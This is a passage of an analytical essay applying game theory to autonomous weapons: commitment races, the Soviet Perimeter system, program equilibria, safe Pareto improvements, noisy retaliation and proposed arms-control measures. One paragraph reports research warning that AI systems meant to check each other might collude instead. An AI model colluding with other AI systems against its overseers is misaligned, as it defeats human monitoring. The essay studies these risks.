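This is negative once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so a fairly small chance of war is enough to deter. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Few people would believe that a government will start a ruinous war on purpose, but more would believe that events might get out of hand. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, observes that in the Cold War this uncertainty came from people, such as a commander who might act rashly, and that it now also comes from software that nobody can fully predict.

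Unpredictability deters only if the challenger can reduce the danger by holding back, so a machine that is equally likely to fire whether or not the challenger lands has no deterrent effect. Let f be the chance that the machine starts a war when nobody has landed. The challenger then has an expected loss of 100f from staying at home, and is deterred only if p exceeds (10 + 100f)/110. If f is 5 per cent, p must be above 13.6 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent when f is zero.

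False firing also harms the machine's owner. If the challenger would land with probability q when there is no machine, the defender's expected loss without one is 10q. With a machine that deters every landing but fires falsely with probability f, the expected loss is 100f. The machine is worth having only if f is less than a tenth of q. A defender who thinks a landing is 20 per cent likely should accept a false-firing risk of no more than 2 per cent.

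Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, applies this reasoning to Korea. American troops there could not stop a full invasion alone, but their deaths would make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Robots cannot die, so replacing the soldiers with robotic sentries might make the American promise to defend South Korea less believable. The United States could restore that credibility by programming the robots to strike North Korean targets if, for example, enough troops crossed the border. South Korea would be convinced that Washington would not call off the strike only if the robots cut communication with their commanders at the moment they decided to attack. Leys warns that a glitch or a large military exercise could trigger a strike.

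A machine that nobody can recall also makes it harder to end a war. In another of Leys's scenarios, American submersibles have orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet, and the fighting then destroys the satellites that link them to their commanders. Two weeks later, during a ceasefire, one of them sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China breaks off the peace talks. China was attacked even though it had stopped fighting, which corresponds to a high f in the island example. Leys cites Schelling's point that coercion needs believable assurances as well as believable threats.

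Like retaliation from submarines, these threats do not depend on speed. But if events move too fast for officers to use their veto, their side is committed in practice, even though its government never chose to be. If the rival doesn't know this, the commitment increases the danger without helping to deter the rival.

### When both sides automate

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can dare, by driving straight on, or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these scores, with A's listed first:

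| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. If driver A thinks driver B will dare with probability q, daring is worth 5 − 14q to A and swerving is worth 3 − 2q, so A should dare if q is below one sixth. Two fleets that both want to pass first through a narrow strait face a similar choice.

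If A visibly locks its machine into daring before B has chosen, B swerves, because swerving gives it 1 and colliding gives it −9. The outcome is unfair, since A gets 5, but there is no collision. This works only if B sees the commitment while it can still swerve.

The danger comes when both sides commit before either has seen what the other did. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If verification takes time, both may do this before either discovers that the demands are incompatible. In chicken, both machines then dare and each side gets −9, whereas people driving their own cars could still have swerved at the last moment.

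The size of this risk depends on how long verification takes compared with the crisis. Suppose each side plans to lock in at a random moment within an hour unless it first detects that its rival has done so, and detection takes ten minutes. Both sides will lock in if their chosen moments are less than ten minutes apart. The probability of this is 1 − (50/60)², or 31 per cent. If detection took one minute, it would be 3 per cent. If automation compressed the whole contest into ten minutes but detection still took ten, both sides would be certain to lock in. Speed therefore increases the risk only when commitment speeds up more than verification does.

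When neither side can verify what the other's machine will do, B should swerve if it thinks the chance that A's machine will dare is greater than one in six. A's claim to have a machine that will dare can therefore work even if B thinks it is probably false. This gives both governments a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true, and a claim that everyone would make carries no information. The worst case is that a government has such a machine and its rival thinks it is bluffing. The model does not determine how far people believe automated threats, so that has to be studied with surveys and wargames.

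Sacks classifies cases of automated retaliation by whether the machine behaves predictably and whether its owner has convinced the enemy that it does. His example is a naval blockade by autonomous vessels that attack anything that comes within a set distance. He considers the blockade most stable when the vessels are predictable and the enemy knows it. If the vessels are unreliable but the enemy thinks they are reliable, deterrence lasts only until the enemy finds out. Sacks therefore recommends testing such weapons openly, though he acknowledges that this reveals military secrets.

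Leys adds that a perfectly predictable weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy, which could, for instance, wait just outside the set distance. Sacks's framework also has crewed ships approaching an automated blockade, and he leaves the case in which machines must interpret each other's signals to later research.

### Commitment races

If the first side to commit wins, both sides will hurry to commit. Kokotajlo argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that this race can end in disaster for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Because such an agent doesn't care how a situation came about, it gives in to a credible threat even if the threat was malicious. It will also threaten anyone it expects to give in, so Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible, perhaps before it has thought through the consequences.

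The race to commit first may take place long before any crisis, among the officials who write the machines' instructions. In the game of chicken, the side that commits first gets 5 points and the other gets 1, so each would give up as many as 4 points to be first. The obvious way to save time is to test the machines less.

The argument is weaker if the sides do not always give in. Suppose B is known to dare with probability r even against a machine locked into daring. Locking in then gives A an expected payoff of 5 − 14r, which is less than the 3 from mutual swerving once r exceeds one seventh. A reputation for occasionally refusing to give in could therefore make the race pointless. But when B has to act, refusing gives it −9 instead of 1, so its refusal also needs to be credible. The two sides might then race to establish reputations for refusing.

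Kokotajlo's assumptions fit governments poorly, because governments care about precedent and about who started a dispute. The assumptions better fit software that simply picks the best response to whatever it observes. A compulsory waiting period before commitments became binding would help in either case, because each side could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. Even then, each might hold out, hoping the other would withdraw first.

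### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the best-known real system of this kind, Perimeter, and put it into service in the mid-1980s. Most of what the public knows about it comes from former Soviet officers and from researchers who interviewed them, including Bruce Blair. In the usual account, Perimeter stayed dormant until leaders activated it in a crisis. It then used sensors to check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and tested whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

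Some accounts describe Perimeter as a fully automatic "dead hand" that could launch without human approval, while others hold that Soviet planners considered full automation and rejected it. It is also unclear how free the crew would have been to refuse once the conditions were met. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders can't tell how it works today.

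Perimeter makes little sense as a threat, because Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War and a system cannot deter an enemy that does not know it exists. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, argued that it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. In his account, leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real instead of launching at once.

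This explanation is plausible, and it fits the models of first strikes and false alarms. But it rests on the testimony of insiders, and nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have waited. No comparable American system is publicly known, so the case provides no evidence of how two such machines would interact.

### Two games about opposing autonomous weapons

Arjun Uppal's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2026), a study for the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in New Delhi, models autonomous weapons on both sides. It uses two small games to analyse a border crisis between India and China. It concludes that such weapons make escalation "structurally rational", although its own numbers largely support the opposite conclusion.

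In one game, each country either defends or pre-empts. Both get 2 points if both defend and 1 if both pre-empt. If only one pre-empts, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by pre-empting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 although they could have had 2. (In one place Uppal gives India 1 point instead of 0 for defending against a Chinese attack. With that score, India would have nothing to gain by pre-empting a China that pre-empts.)

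Uppal then adds autonomous weapons that answer any attack immediately. The attacker's score falls from 3 to 1, because it now faces a fight, and the victim's rises from 0 to 1. One country's scores change as follows:

| | Rival defends | Rival pre-empts |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 0 without automatic reply; 1 with it |
| Pre-empt | 3 without automatic reply; 1 with it | 1 |

With the automatic reply, a country that expects its rival to defend gets 2 by defending and 1 by pre-empting. If it expects an attack, it gets 1 either way. Defending is therefore never worse than pre-empting and sometimes better. This is the standard argument for automated deterrence, and it holds as long as both sides know about the reply and a surprise attack can't disable it.

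In the other game, one state can accept the status quo, which gives both states 0, or make a threat. If it threatens, its rival can concede, which gives the threatener 1 and the rival −2, or escalate. If the rival escalates, the first state must choose between giving up, which gives it −2, and war, which gives both −1. It would choose war. The rival foresees this and would still escalate, because it prefers −1 to the −2 from conceding. A threat would therefore leave the first state with −1 instead of 0, so it makes no threat, although Uppal calls escalation the "default equilibrium".

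The game does support a narrower warning about accidents. Peace holds because nobody makes a threat on purpose. If an accident happens, such as a patrol straying across the border in fog in one of Uppal's scenarios, and a machine treats it as a threat, the best replies on both sides always lead straight to war, whether the replies take a second or a day.

Uppal also argues that compressed decision times and lower risks to soldiers encourage escalation. Neither game includes time, so the claim about speed does not follow from the models. Lower risks to soldiers could change the outcome of the second game, but only if they made the state considering a threat prefer war to the status quo.

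### Programs that read each other

Conditional instructions offer another way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, supposed that each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. With the scores from the border game before automatic replies, India and China could both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, defend. Otherwise, pre-empt.*

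The texts match, so both machines defend and each country gets 2. If India submits "always pre-empt" instead, the texts no longer match, China's machine pre-empts too, and India gets 1. If India submits "always defend", it gets 0. No alternative gets India more than 1, so India has no reason to switch, and neither does China. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Restraint holds even though the two countries play only once and can't punish cheating later.

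The scores stay the same if the machines act within a millisecond, because the governments made the important choice when they submitted the programs.

Tennenholtz also proved that readable programs can sustain any combination of plans that gives each player at least their threat point, which is the lowest score to which the others can hold that player. In the border game the threat point is 1, so readable programs make mutual defence possible, but they don't make it likely, because they can also sustain much worse arrangements. For example, India might always defend while China pre-empts half the time, giving average scores of 1 for India and 2.5 for China. India gains nothing by deviating, since China's program would then pre-empt every time.

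Conditional instructions can also contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Two weapons ordered to fire one more missile than the enemy would have the same problem, and if they took turns, the number of missiles fired would keep growing. The paper avoids this circularity by making each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment, not on the action that results from it.

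In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than hiring a tough one, and if both spouses do so, they settle amicably. The lawyers don't have to be identical, as long as each knows the other's type. For weapons, a trusted inspector might provide this knowledge by certifying a class of software.

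Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any two-player game, voluntary commitments of this kind can reach every outcome that gives both players at least their threat points, including outcomes that require a joint lottery. The result is called a folk theorem because it resembles a well-known theorem about repeated games. Suppose two states can each fight for a territory or relinquish it. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if both relinquish, both get 0. If they randomise separately, the best equal average payoff is about 3.1 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes neither does. If they use a shared coin toss to decide who gets the territory, each gets an average of 5.

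Cooperation that depends on an exact comparison of program texts is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program is enough to end it. Two navies' software would never match line by line. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison with logical proof. Its programs can cooperate with differently written programs, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

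*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that defects unless it finds a proof, below a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough. Each then finds a proof that the other will cooperate, even though the other's cooperation depends on a proof of the same kind.

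Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation. They treat this as a warning, because AI systems that ought to check each other might collude instead. For rival armed forces, the result is mildly encouraging because it suggests that some restraint may be possible without full access to the enemy's code.

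### Making a clash harmless

The folk theorems do not determine which of the many possible agreements two rivals should choose. In the game of chicken, if each side expects the other to swerve, neither sees a compromise as an improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for changes that both sides could accept without agreeing on what would otherwise happen. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the instructions of both sides' representatives that leaves each side at least as well off, however the representatives would have played under the original instructions.

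In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, backed by an army, or refrain. If both demand it, the countries go to war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to raise no army and to send only a political leader to make any demand. Two rival demands would then be harmless, but the countries would also tell their commissions to treat this outcome as being as bad as war.

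| What the commissions choose | Result under the original instructions | Result under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | War: −3, −3 | Rival claims without war: 1, 1 |
| One demands, the other refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices. The only change is that they now cause a harmless dispute whenever they would have caused a war. For instance, if each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, there would have been a war in one case out of 16. The new instructions raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1.

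The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption may be easier to satisfy with software than with people, who would know that the war was not real. Each country must also make its new instructions conditional on the other's. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and get 5, while the neighbour got −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that programs that read each other's code can enforce this condition, as long as each country's expected payoff under the original instructions is at least its threat point.

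A fully harmless substitute is not always available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments to a version of chicken in which one player can also concede. The players commit to act on the result, then choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If both write "dare", they actually collide with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each −2 on average instead of −9. The other outcomes also improve, in proportions that leave the incentives unchanged.

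A military version might replace the fighting with a simulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes AIs that bargain as they otherwise would but accept the outcome of a simulated war if they fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses a similar construction called renegotiation, in which programs replace a bad outcome with a better one when their original demands clash.

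Either side may still refuse. A government that expects any clash to be harmless may write more aggressive demands into its instructions, and its rival will then prefer not to take part. The two may also favour different improvements, which brings back the original dispute. According to the Center, the existing proof that each side would want to join assumes that both commit independently and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different instructions. Verifying this requires more than inspecting what a machine did in a test.

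### What the readable machines would require

These results assume that each side can read the other's instructions. Armed forces have strong reasons to keep their instructions secret, because an enemy who knows exactly when a weapon will fire can plan around it. If the weapon relies on a neural network, its developers may not be able to explain its decisions even with full access. Governments might instead publish only a short rule that limits what the network can do, such as a ban on firing at ships that have not fired. Such a rule would reveal less than the full instructions and be easier to check.

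Readable rules would also have helped when radar software mistook sea clutter for a missile in the exchange between the two fleets. If B's officers had known that A's system automatically launches interceptors at anything resembling a missile, they could have written B's rules to treat such a launch as defensive. The radar error would still have occurred, because publishing a rule does not correct the data it uses.

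Reading a program is of little use if the weapon runs a different one. Schelling saw the same problem with warning systems, whose settings an officer can change after the inspector leaves. A secret override has the same effect. Suppose India and China submit matching programs in the border game, but India keeps a hidden switch that lets it pre-empt. Using the switch raises India's score from 2 to 3, so India will use it. If China suspects this, it expects a score of 2(1 − s) from keeping to the agreement, where s is the probability it assigns to a hidden attack. Once s exceeds one half, China does better by pre-empting openly, which scores 1.

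An open veto is much less harmful if it can only stop an attack. The agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement appears to rule out a machine that nobody can overrule, at least for major strikes. Suppose Chinese officers can cancel their machine's attack and would do so with probability v. If India abandons its agreement with China and pre-empts, it gets 3 when they cancel and 1 when they don't, or 1 + 2v on average. This is less than the 2 it gets from restraint as long as v is below one half. Human vetoes are therefore compatible with that agreement, provided that each government expects the other's officers to let a justified reply go ahead more often than not. If the machines act too fast for anyone to use the veto, the threat becomes stronger, but the officers can't cancel an attack that the machine launches by mistake.

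## Models of de-escalation under error and speed

When a machine attacks by mistake and nobody can cancel the attack, the outcome depends on how the other side's machine responds. Never retaliating invites further attacks, but always retaliating can turn one error into a long exchange. Game theorists study this trade-off with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides choose each round whether to hold fire or strike. In the standard version, each side gets 3 points in a round if both hold fire and 1 if both strike. If only one strikes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

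### Forgiving some attacks

Tit-for-tat is the best-known rule for this game. A machine that follows it holds fire in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. If there are no errors, two such machines hold fire in every round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the rule famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), after it won two computer tournaments he had organised.

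Suppose A strikes by mistake in round 10:

| Round | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | holds | strikes (error) | holds | strikes | holds |
| B | holds | holds | strikes | holds | strikes |

B strikes in round 11 because A struck in round 10, and A strikes in round 12 because B struck in round 11. The two sides keep taking turns retaliating for a single mistake, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another error can end the pattern or make it worse. If B fails to strike in round 11, both go back to holding. If A strikes in round 11 when it should hold, both strike in every round until another error occurs.

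Over time, each machine holds only half the time. Let c be the long-run chance that a machine holds in a given round, and e the chance that it does the opposite of what its rule requires. A machine holds if its rival held and it makes no error, or if its rival struck and it does make one:

c = (1 − e)c + e(1 − c)

The only solution is c = ½ for any error rate e above zero, so more reliable machines only slow the decline to that level. If 1 move in 100 is an error, the chance of holding falls from 100 to 75 per cent in about 34 rounds. That takes almost a day and a half at one round an hour, and about half a minute at one round a second.

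Faster play also brings the first error sooner. If each machine errs once in 1,000 moves, the first error on either side comes after about 500 rounds on average, which is three weeks at one round an hour and about eight minutes at one round a second. This assumes, as Schelling's game with turns does, that every decision brings its own risk of error.

A more forgiving machine ignores some strikes. Let q be the chance that it holds after its rival has struck. A rival that strikes once and then holds again gains 2 points in the round of the strike, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − q, which costs it 3 points. The strike therefore doesn't pay as long as

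3(1 − q) ≥ 2

so q can be at most one third. A rival that strikes in every round averages 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is no more than 3 as long as q is at most one half. The limit of one third is stricter, so it decides the matter: the machine can forgive one strike in three without making strikes profitable. Per Molander published this kind of calculation in 1985. Nowak and Sigmund (1992), in *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations*, found that a rule close to this one eventually took over when they let simulated populations of strategies evolve.

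With an error in 1 of every 100 moves, two machines that forgive one strike in three hold fire 97 per cent of the time, a large improvement over strict tit-for-tat. Each strike provokes two thirds of a further strike on average, so each error leads to about three strikes, including the mistaken one, whereas under strict tit-for-tat the retaliation would not stop on its own.

The more a crisis rewards a surprise attack, the less often a machine can safely forgive. If striking a side that holds fire earned 5.5 points instead of 5, the safe rate of forgiveness would fall from one in three to one in six. At 6 points it would be zero. The model also assumes that a side can still play the next round after absorbing a strike, which may not be true of a ship.

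*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) examines contrition as another remedy. A contrite machine that has struck by mistake doesn't respond to the retaliation. This ends the exchange quickly without rewarding aggressors, but the machine must be able to detect its own mistake. Fleet A's system could not, because its radar software had classified sea clutter as a missile, so it would have treated B's reply as a second unprovoked attack. Forgiveness works against both kinds of error because it doesn't depend on identifying who was at fault.

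### Taking the first steps down

If two tit-for-tat machines are striking each other in every round, either one can end the exchange by holding for two rounds in a row. If A holds for only one round, B copies the hold in the next round while A copies B's last strike, and the two fall into the alternating pattern.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar approach for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites the rival to respond. It continues taking such steps for some time even if the rival does nothing, and takes larger ones once the rival reciprocates. It keeps enough force to defend itself throughout, and answers any attempt to exploit it with limited retaliation.

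The usual example is from June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. By August the two superpowers had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning such tests. This is imperfect evidence for Osgood's idea, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few months earlier and they had been negotiating a test ban for years.

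Richardson's equations show why the kind of step matters. In the stable pair of countries used earlier, each rests at a level of 5. If A cuts its arms to 3 but keeps the same coefficients and grievance, both countries drift back to 5. If A permanently lowers its grievance from 1 to 0, it settles at about 2.2 and B at 2.8, although B has not changed its policy. In the unstable pair, which armed without end from a level of 6, both countries disarm if A alone cuts from 6 to just under 4, because the combined total falls below 10, twice the balance level of 5. However, A is much weaker than B for a while, and the equations leave out what B might do in that time.

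Osgood's approach therefore works only if the rival responds to what it sees, interprets the step correctly, and cannot gain a decisive advantage from it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, added a condition that instead favors larger steps. A step reassures only if an aggressive state would lose too much by taking it to deceive its rival, so very small steps may not reassure.

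At machine speed there is no time for a series of announcements, so governments would have to take these steps before or after an exchange. The steps would also have to be visible, like the measures Schelling preferred. Governments could move ships out of range, for example, but could not rely on a milder software setting that the other side cannot see.

### Talk between frightened rivals

Sending a message is quicker than withdrawing a fleet, but an aggressive government also has good reason to send peaceful messages. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) asked whether cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that use no resources and bind nobody, can still help.

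A numerical version of their game shows the problem. Two governments each decide whether to arm. Each government's cost of arming is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 9, and each knows only its own cost. A government gains 1, minus its cost of arming, if it alone arms, and loses 10 if only its rival arms. If neither arms, both get 0.

Governments with a cost below 1, about 11 per cent of them, arm whatever the rival does. The other 89 per cent would prefer that neither side armed, but they can't rule out an aggressive rival. If p is the chance that the rival arms, a government does better to arm when its cost is below 1 + 9p. With p at one ninth, this threshold is 2, so governments with costs between 1 and 2 also arm. That raises p to two ninths and the threshold to 3, and the process repeats until every government arms.

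Fear does spiral between rational players here, unlike in Schelling's simple game, because neither side knows how aggressive the other is.

Baliga and Sjöström proved that cheap talk can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if aggressive governments are rare enough. The most aggressive still claim to be peaceful, because they want an unarmed rival. But moderately tough governments care most about predicting the rival's choice correctly, and sending an honest tough message makes that choice easier to predict. If governments with arming costs between 1 and 4 identify themselves in this way, one in six of the rest is aggressive, which puts the threshold for arming at 2.5. The remaining peaceful governments all have costs above 4, so none of them arms and the spiral stops.

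The result shows only that talk can work, because the same game has another equilibrium in which nobody believes any message and everyone arms. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström also showed that an outside extremist who can send a public message may be able to provoke a conflict between two governments. Machines can exchange messages in milliseconds, so speed does not prevent talk, but a machine's message is informative only if the officers who programmed it had a reason to make it honest.

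### Signals of restraint that cost something

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider cheap talk weak evidence when the stakes are high. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Automated replies are a different subject, but their classification of costly signals applies to both:

- **Sunk costs** fall at once, whatever the sender does later.
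- **Instalment costs** fall later, also regardless of what the sender does.
- **Tied hands** impose a cost only if the sender breaks its word.
- **Reducible costs** fall at once, but the sender recovers them by keeping its word.

Sunk costs are a poor way to signal restraint. In the repeated game, two sides that distrust each other both strike, and each gets 1 point. If a peaceful side wins its rival's trust, both hold and it gets 3, so trust is worth 2 points to it. If an aggressive side wins the same trust, it strikes while its rival holds and gets 5, so trust is worth 4. The aggressive side will therefore accept any sunk cost that a peaceful side would accept. Instalment costs have the same flaw.

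A tied-hands signal, which commits the sender to a penalty for striking, can distinguish a peaceful side from one planning a surprise attack. If the penalty is more than 2 points, a surprise attack is worth less than the 3 points from holding, while a peaceful side loses nothing. The usual penalty is damage to reputation, which depends on others' willingness to punish a broken promise. A forfeitable deposit, a reducible cost, avoids this dependence, although Patell and Guest acknowledge that states have little experience with such arrangements.

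They identify two further difficulties. The penalty must outweigh what the sender could gain later, when the sender may be far stronger. The sender's intentions may also change after the signal, as a weapon's rules can after a software update. Removing the means of attack would solve both problems if the rival could verify it. A navy could leave its anti-ship missiles ashore, for example, but many warships fire these missiles and interceptors from the same launch cells, so an inspector would have to look inside the cells.

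### Pausing both sides

Besides giving people time to find an error, a pause in automated responses slows a spiral that contains no error. In Richardson's equations, it stops the reactions while restraint continues to lower each side's level. Suppose that two identical fleets, with reaction coefficient k and restraint coefficient a, both pause for a fraction f of the time. Their average reaction falls to (1 − f)k, so they are stable if

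f > 1 − a/k

With a at 1 per hour and k at 1.2, the fleets need to pause for only a little over ten minutes each hour. If automation raises k to 8 and leaves restraint as slow as before, they must pause for more than 52 minutes each hour. As with delayed restraint, the pause helps only if orders to stand down still go through.

The formula that Barrett and colleagues used for nuclear alarms gives a rough idea of how long a pause should last to catch errors. If officers need 3.5 minutes on average to identify a false alarm, a ten-minute pause would leave about 6 per cent of false alarms unresolved.

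A one-sided pause can give the other side a reason to attack. In the Indian-Chinese border game, automatic replies lowered the attacker's score from 3 to 1, which made it better to defend and get 2. If India switches off its automatic replies and China knows it, China can get 3 by attacking. A pause on both sides has the same weakness if it covers defences, because either side could break it. If interceptors stay active and defeat a surprise attack with probability s, the attacker's average score is 3 − 2s, which is lower than the 2 it gets by defending when s is above one half. Pauses are therefore safest when they suspend attacks but leave interceptors running.

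*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a military circuit breaker modelled on the trading halts of stock exchanges. Treaties would require every side's AI systems to measure escalation, for example by the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, all sides would pause or reduce offensive operations but continue surveillance. The paper acknowledges that nobody can halt all sides in a battle as an exchange can halt all trading, and that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the breaker. It also accepts that defenders might suffer short-term defeats for the sake of preventing a wider war.

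The case for a breaker on all sides rests on the argument that human oversight without one "may only delay rather than prevent battlefield escalation". This is right if officers think about each reply but approve them all. If each hostile act provokes 1.2 replies on average, the chain still tends to grow, only more slowly. But if officers on side B cancel half of its replies, each of A's acts provokes only 0.6 replies from B. Each of those provokes 1.2 from A, so each act by A leads to an average of 0.72 further acts by A, and the chain dies out. Human control on one side can therefore stop a spiral of replies if officers use it to cancel enough of them. It cannot stop an enemy that would attack whatever the reply, and a commander whose ships are sinking may stop cancelling replies.

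### Removing the reward for being slightly faster

When a pause ends, both sides may race to fire first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) describes a similar race in financial markets, where stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a trader has a standing offer to sell a share for $100 when news raises its value to $101. The trader rushes to withdraw the offer while nine others rush to accept it. If all ten are equally fast, the trader loses the race nine times out of ten.

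Faster technology doesn't end the race for speed. Budish and his colleagues compared the prices of futures on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, and a New York fund that tracks the same index. Whenever one price moved before the other, the fastest trader could profit from the gap. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each stayed about the same.

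Their remedy is to collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and process them together at a single price. The trader's withdrawal then usually arrives in the same batch as the nine attempts to buy, and it takes effect before any trade. A speed advantage of δ matters only if the news comes in the last δ of an interval of length τ, which happens in a fraction δ/τ of cases. With a tenth of a second between batches, an advantage of a tenth of a millisecond matters in one case in a thousand.

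A military version might let automated systems launch attacks only on the minute. Suppose an alarming event occurs at a random moment and A's system reacts half a second faster than B's. A could fire a full minute before B only if the event fell within one particular half-second of that minute, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. In Canavan's example, a side entered a confrontation only if it was more than 88 per cent sure of striking first, and a half-second advantage could no longer make it that sure.

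Batching would still reward surprise, because a government that has planned an attack can launch it on the minute against a rival that suspects nothing. Batching also depends on an exchange that controls the computer everyone trades on, and nobody has that control over missiles at sea. A launch at twenty seconds past the minute would clearly break the rule, but the missile would already be in the air. Interceptors would also need an exemption, since they might otherwise wait most of a minute while a missile approached.

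### Rules for encounters between autonomous weapons

Governments could agree in advance on how their machines should behave toward one another. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled mainly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft. The proposed agreement might add notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents.

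Such rules avoid part of the verification problem because a rival can see whether a drone keeps its distance without seeing its code. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why inspecting the code would be much harder. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring neutron emissions, but no comparable test can establish in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

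One rule CNAS considers is a "shoot-second" posture, under which autonomous systems fire only if an opponent has fired at them. If everyone adopted it and no machine ever made an error, no machine would start a fight. The rule would not have prevented the sea-clutter incident unless the agreement also specified that launching interceptors does not count as shooting. Even then, a false detection could lead a machine to fire back at a ship that had not fired.

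CNAS also suggests keeping autonomous systems out of some areas, such as a border where a lost patrol could set off automatic responses. A narrower limit might allow machines to patrol there but require a person to approve any shot. Governments may refuse to keep their machines out of the most dangerous places, which are often disputed, because withdrawing could look like giving up a claim. CNAS therefore expects exclusion zones to work best where both sides already acknowledge the dispute and have arrangements for avoiding clashes.

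Machines could also use lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. Opponents would need a reason to believe these signals, and CNAS warns that a trusted but misunderstood signal could be worse than no signal.

Past rules and agreements give some reason for caution. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow set procedures when capturing merchant ships. Submarines couldn't comply without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that makes an autonomous weapon much easier to destroy could fail in the same way. The United States and China already have agreements on air and sea encounters, from 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them have continued.

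There is still little work on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an agreement was feasible. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on these measures that day than in all the time before it. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises an argument for acting now, while the future of military AI is still uncertain enough for rules to influence it.

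### Official talks in December 2026

Governments have not adopted an agreement of this kind. The United States and China declined to sign the commitment at the 2026 summit on military AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma" because a country that restricts its own forces may help an enemy that doesn't. In Geneva, 128 countries agreed on a framework for autonomous weapons, but it is not binding, and human rights groups criticised it for weakening protections for civilians (OECD, *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

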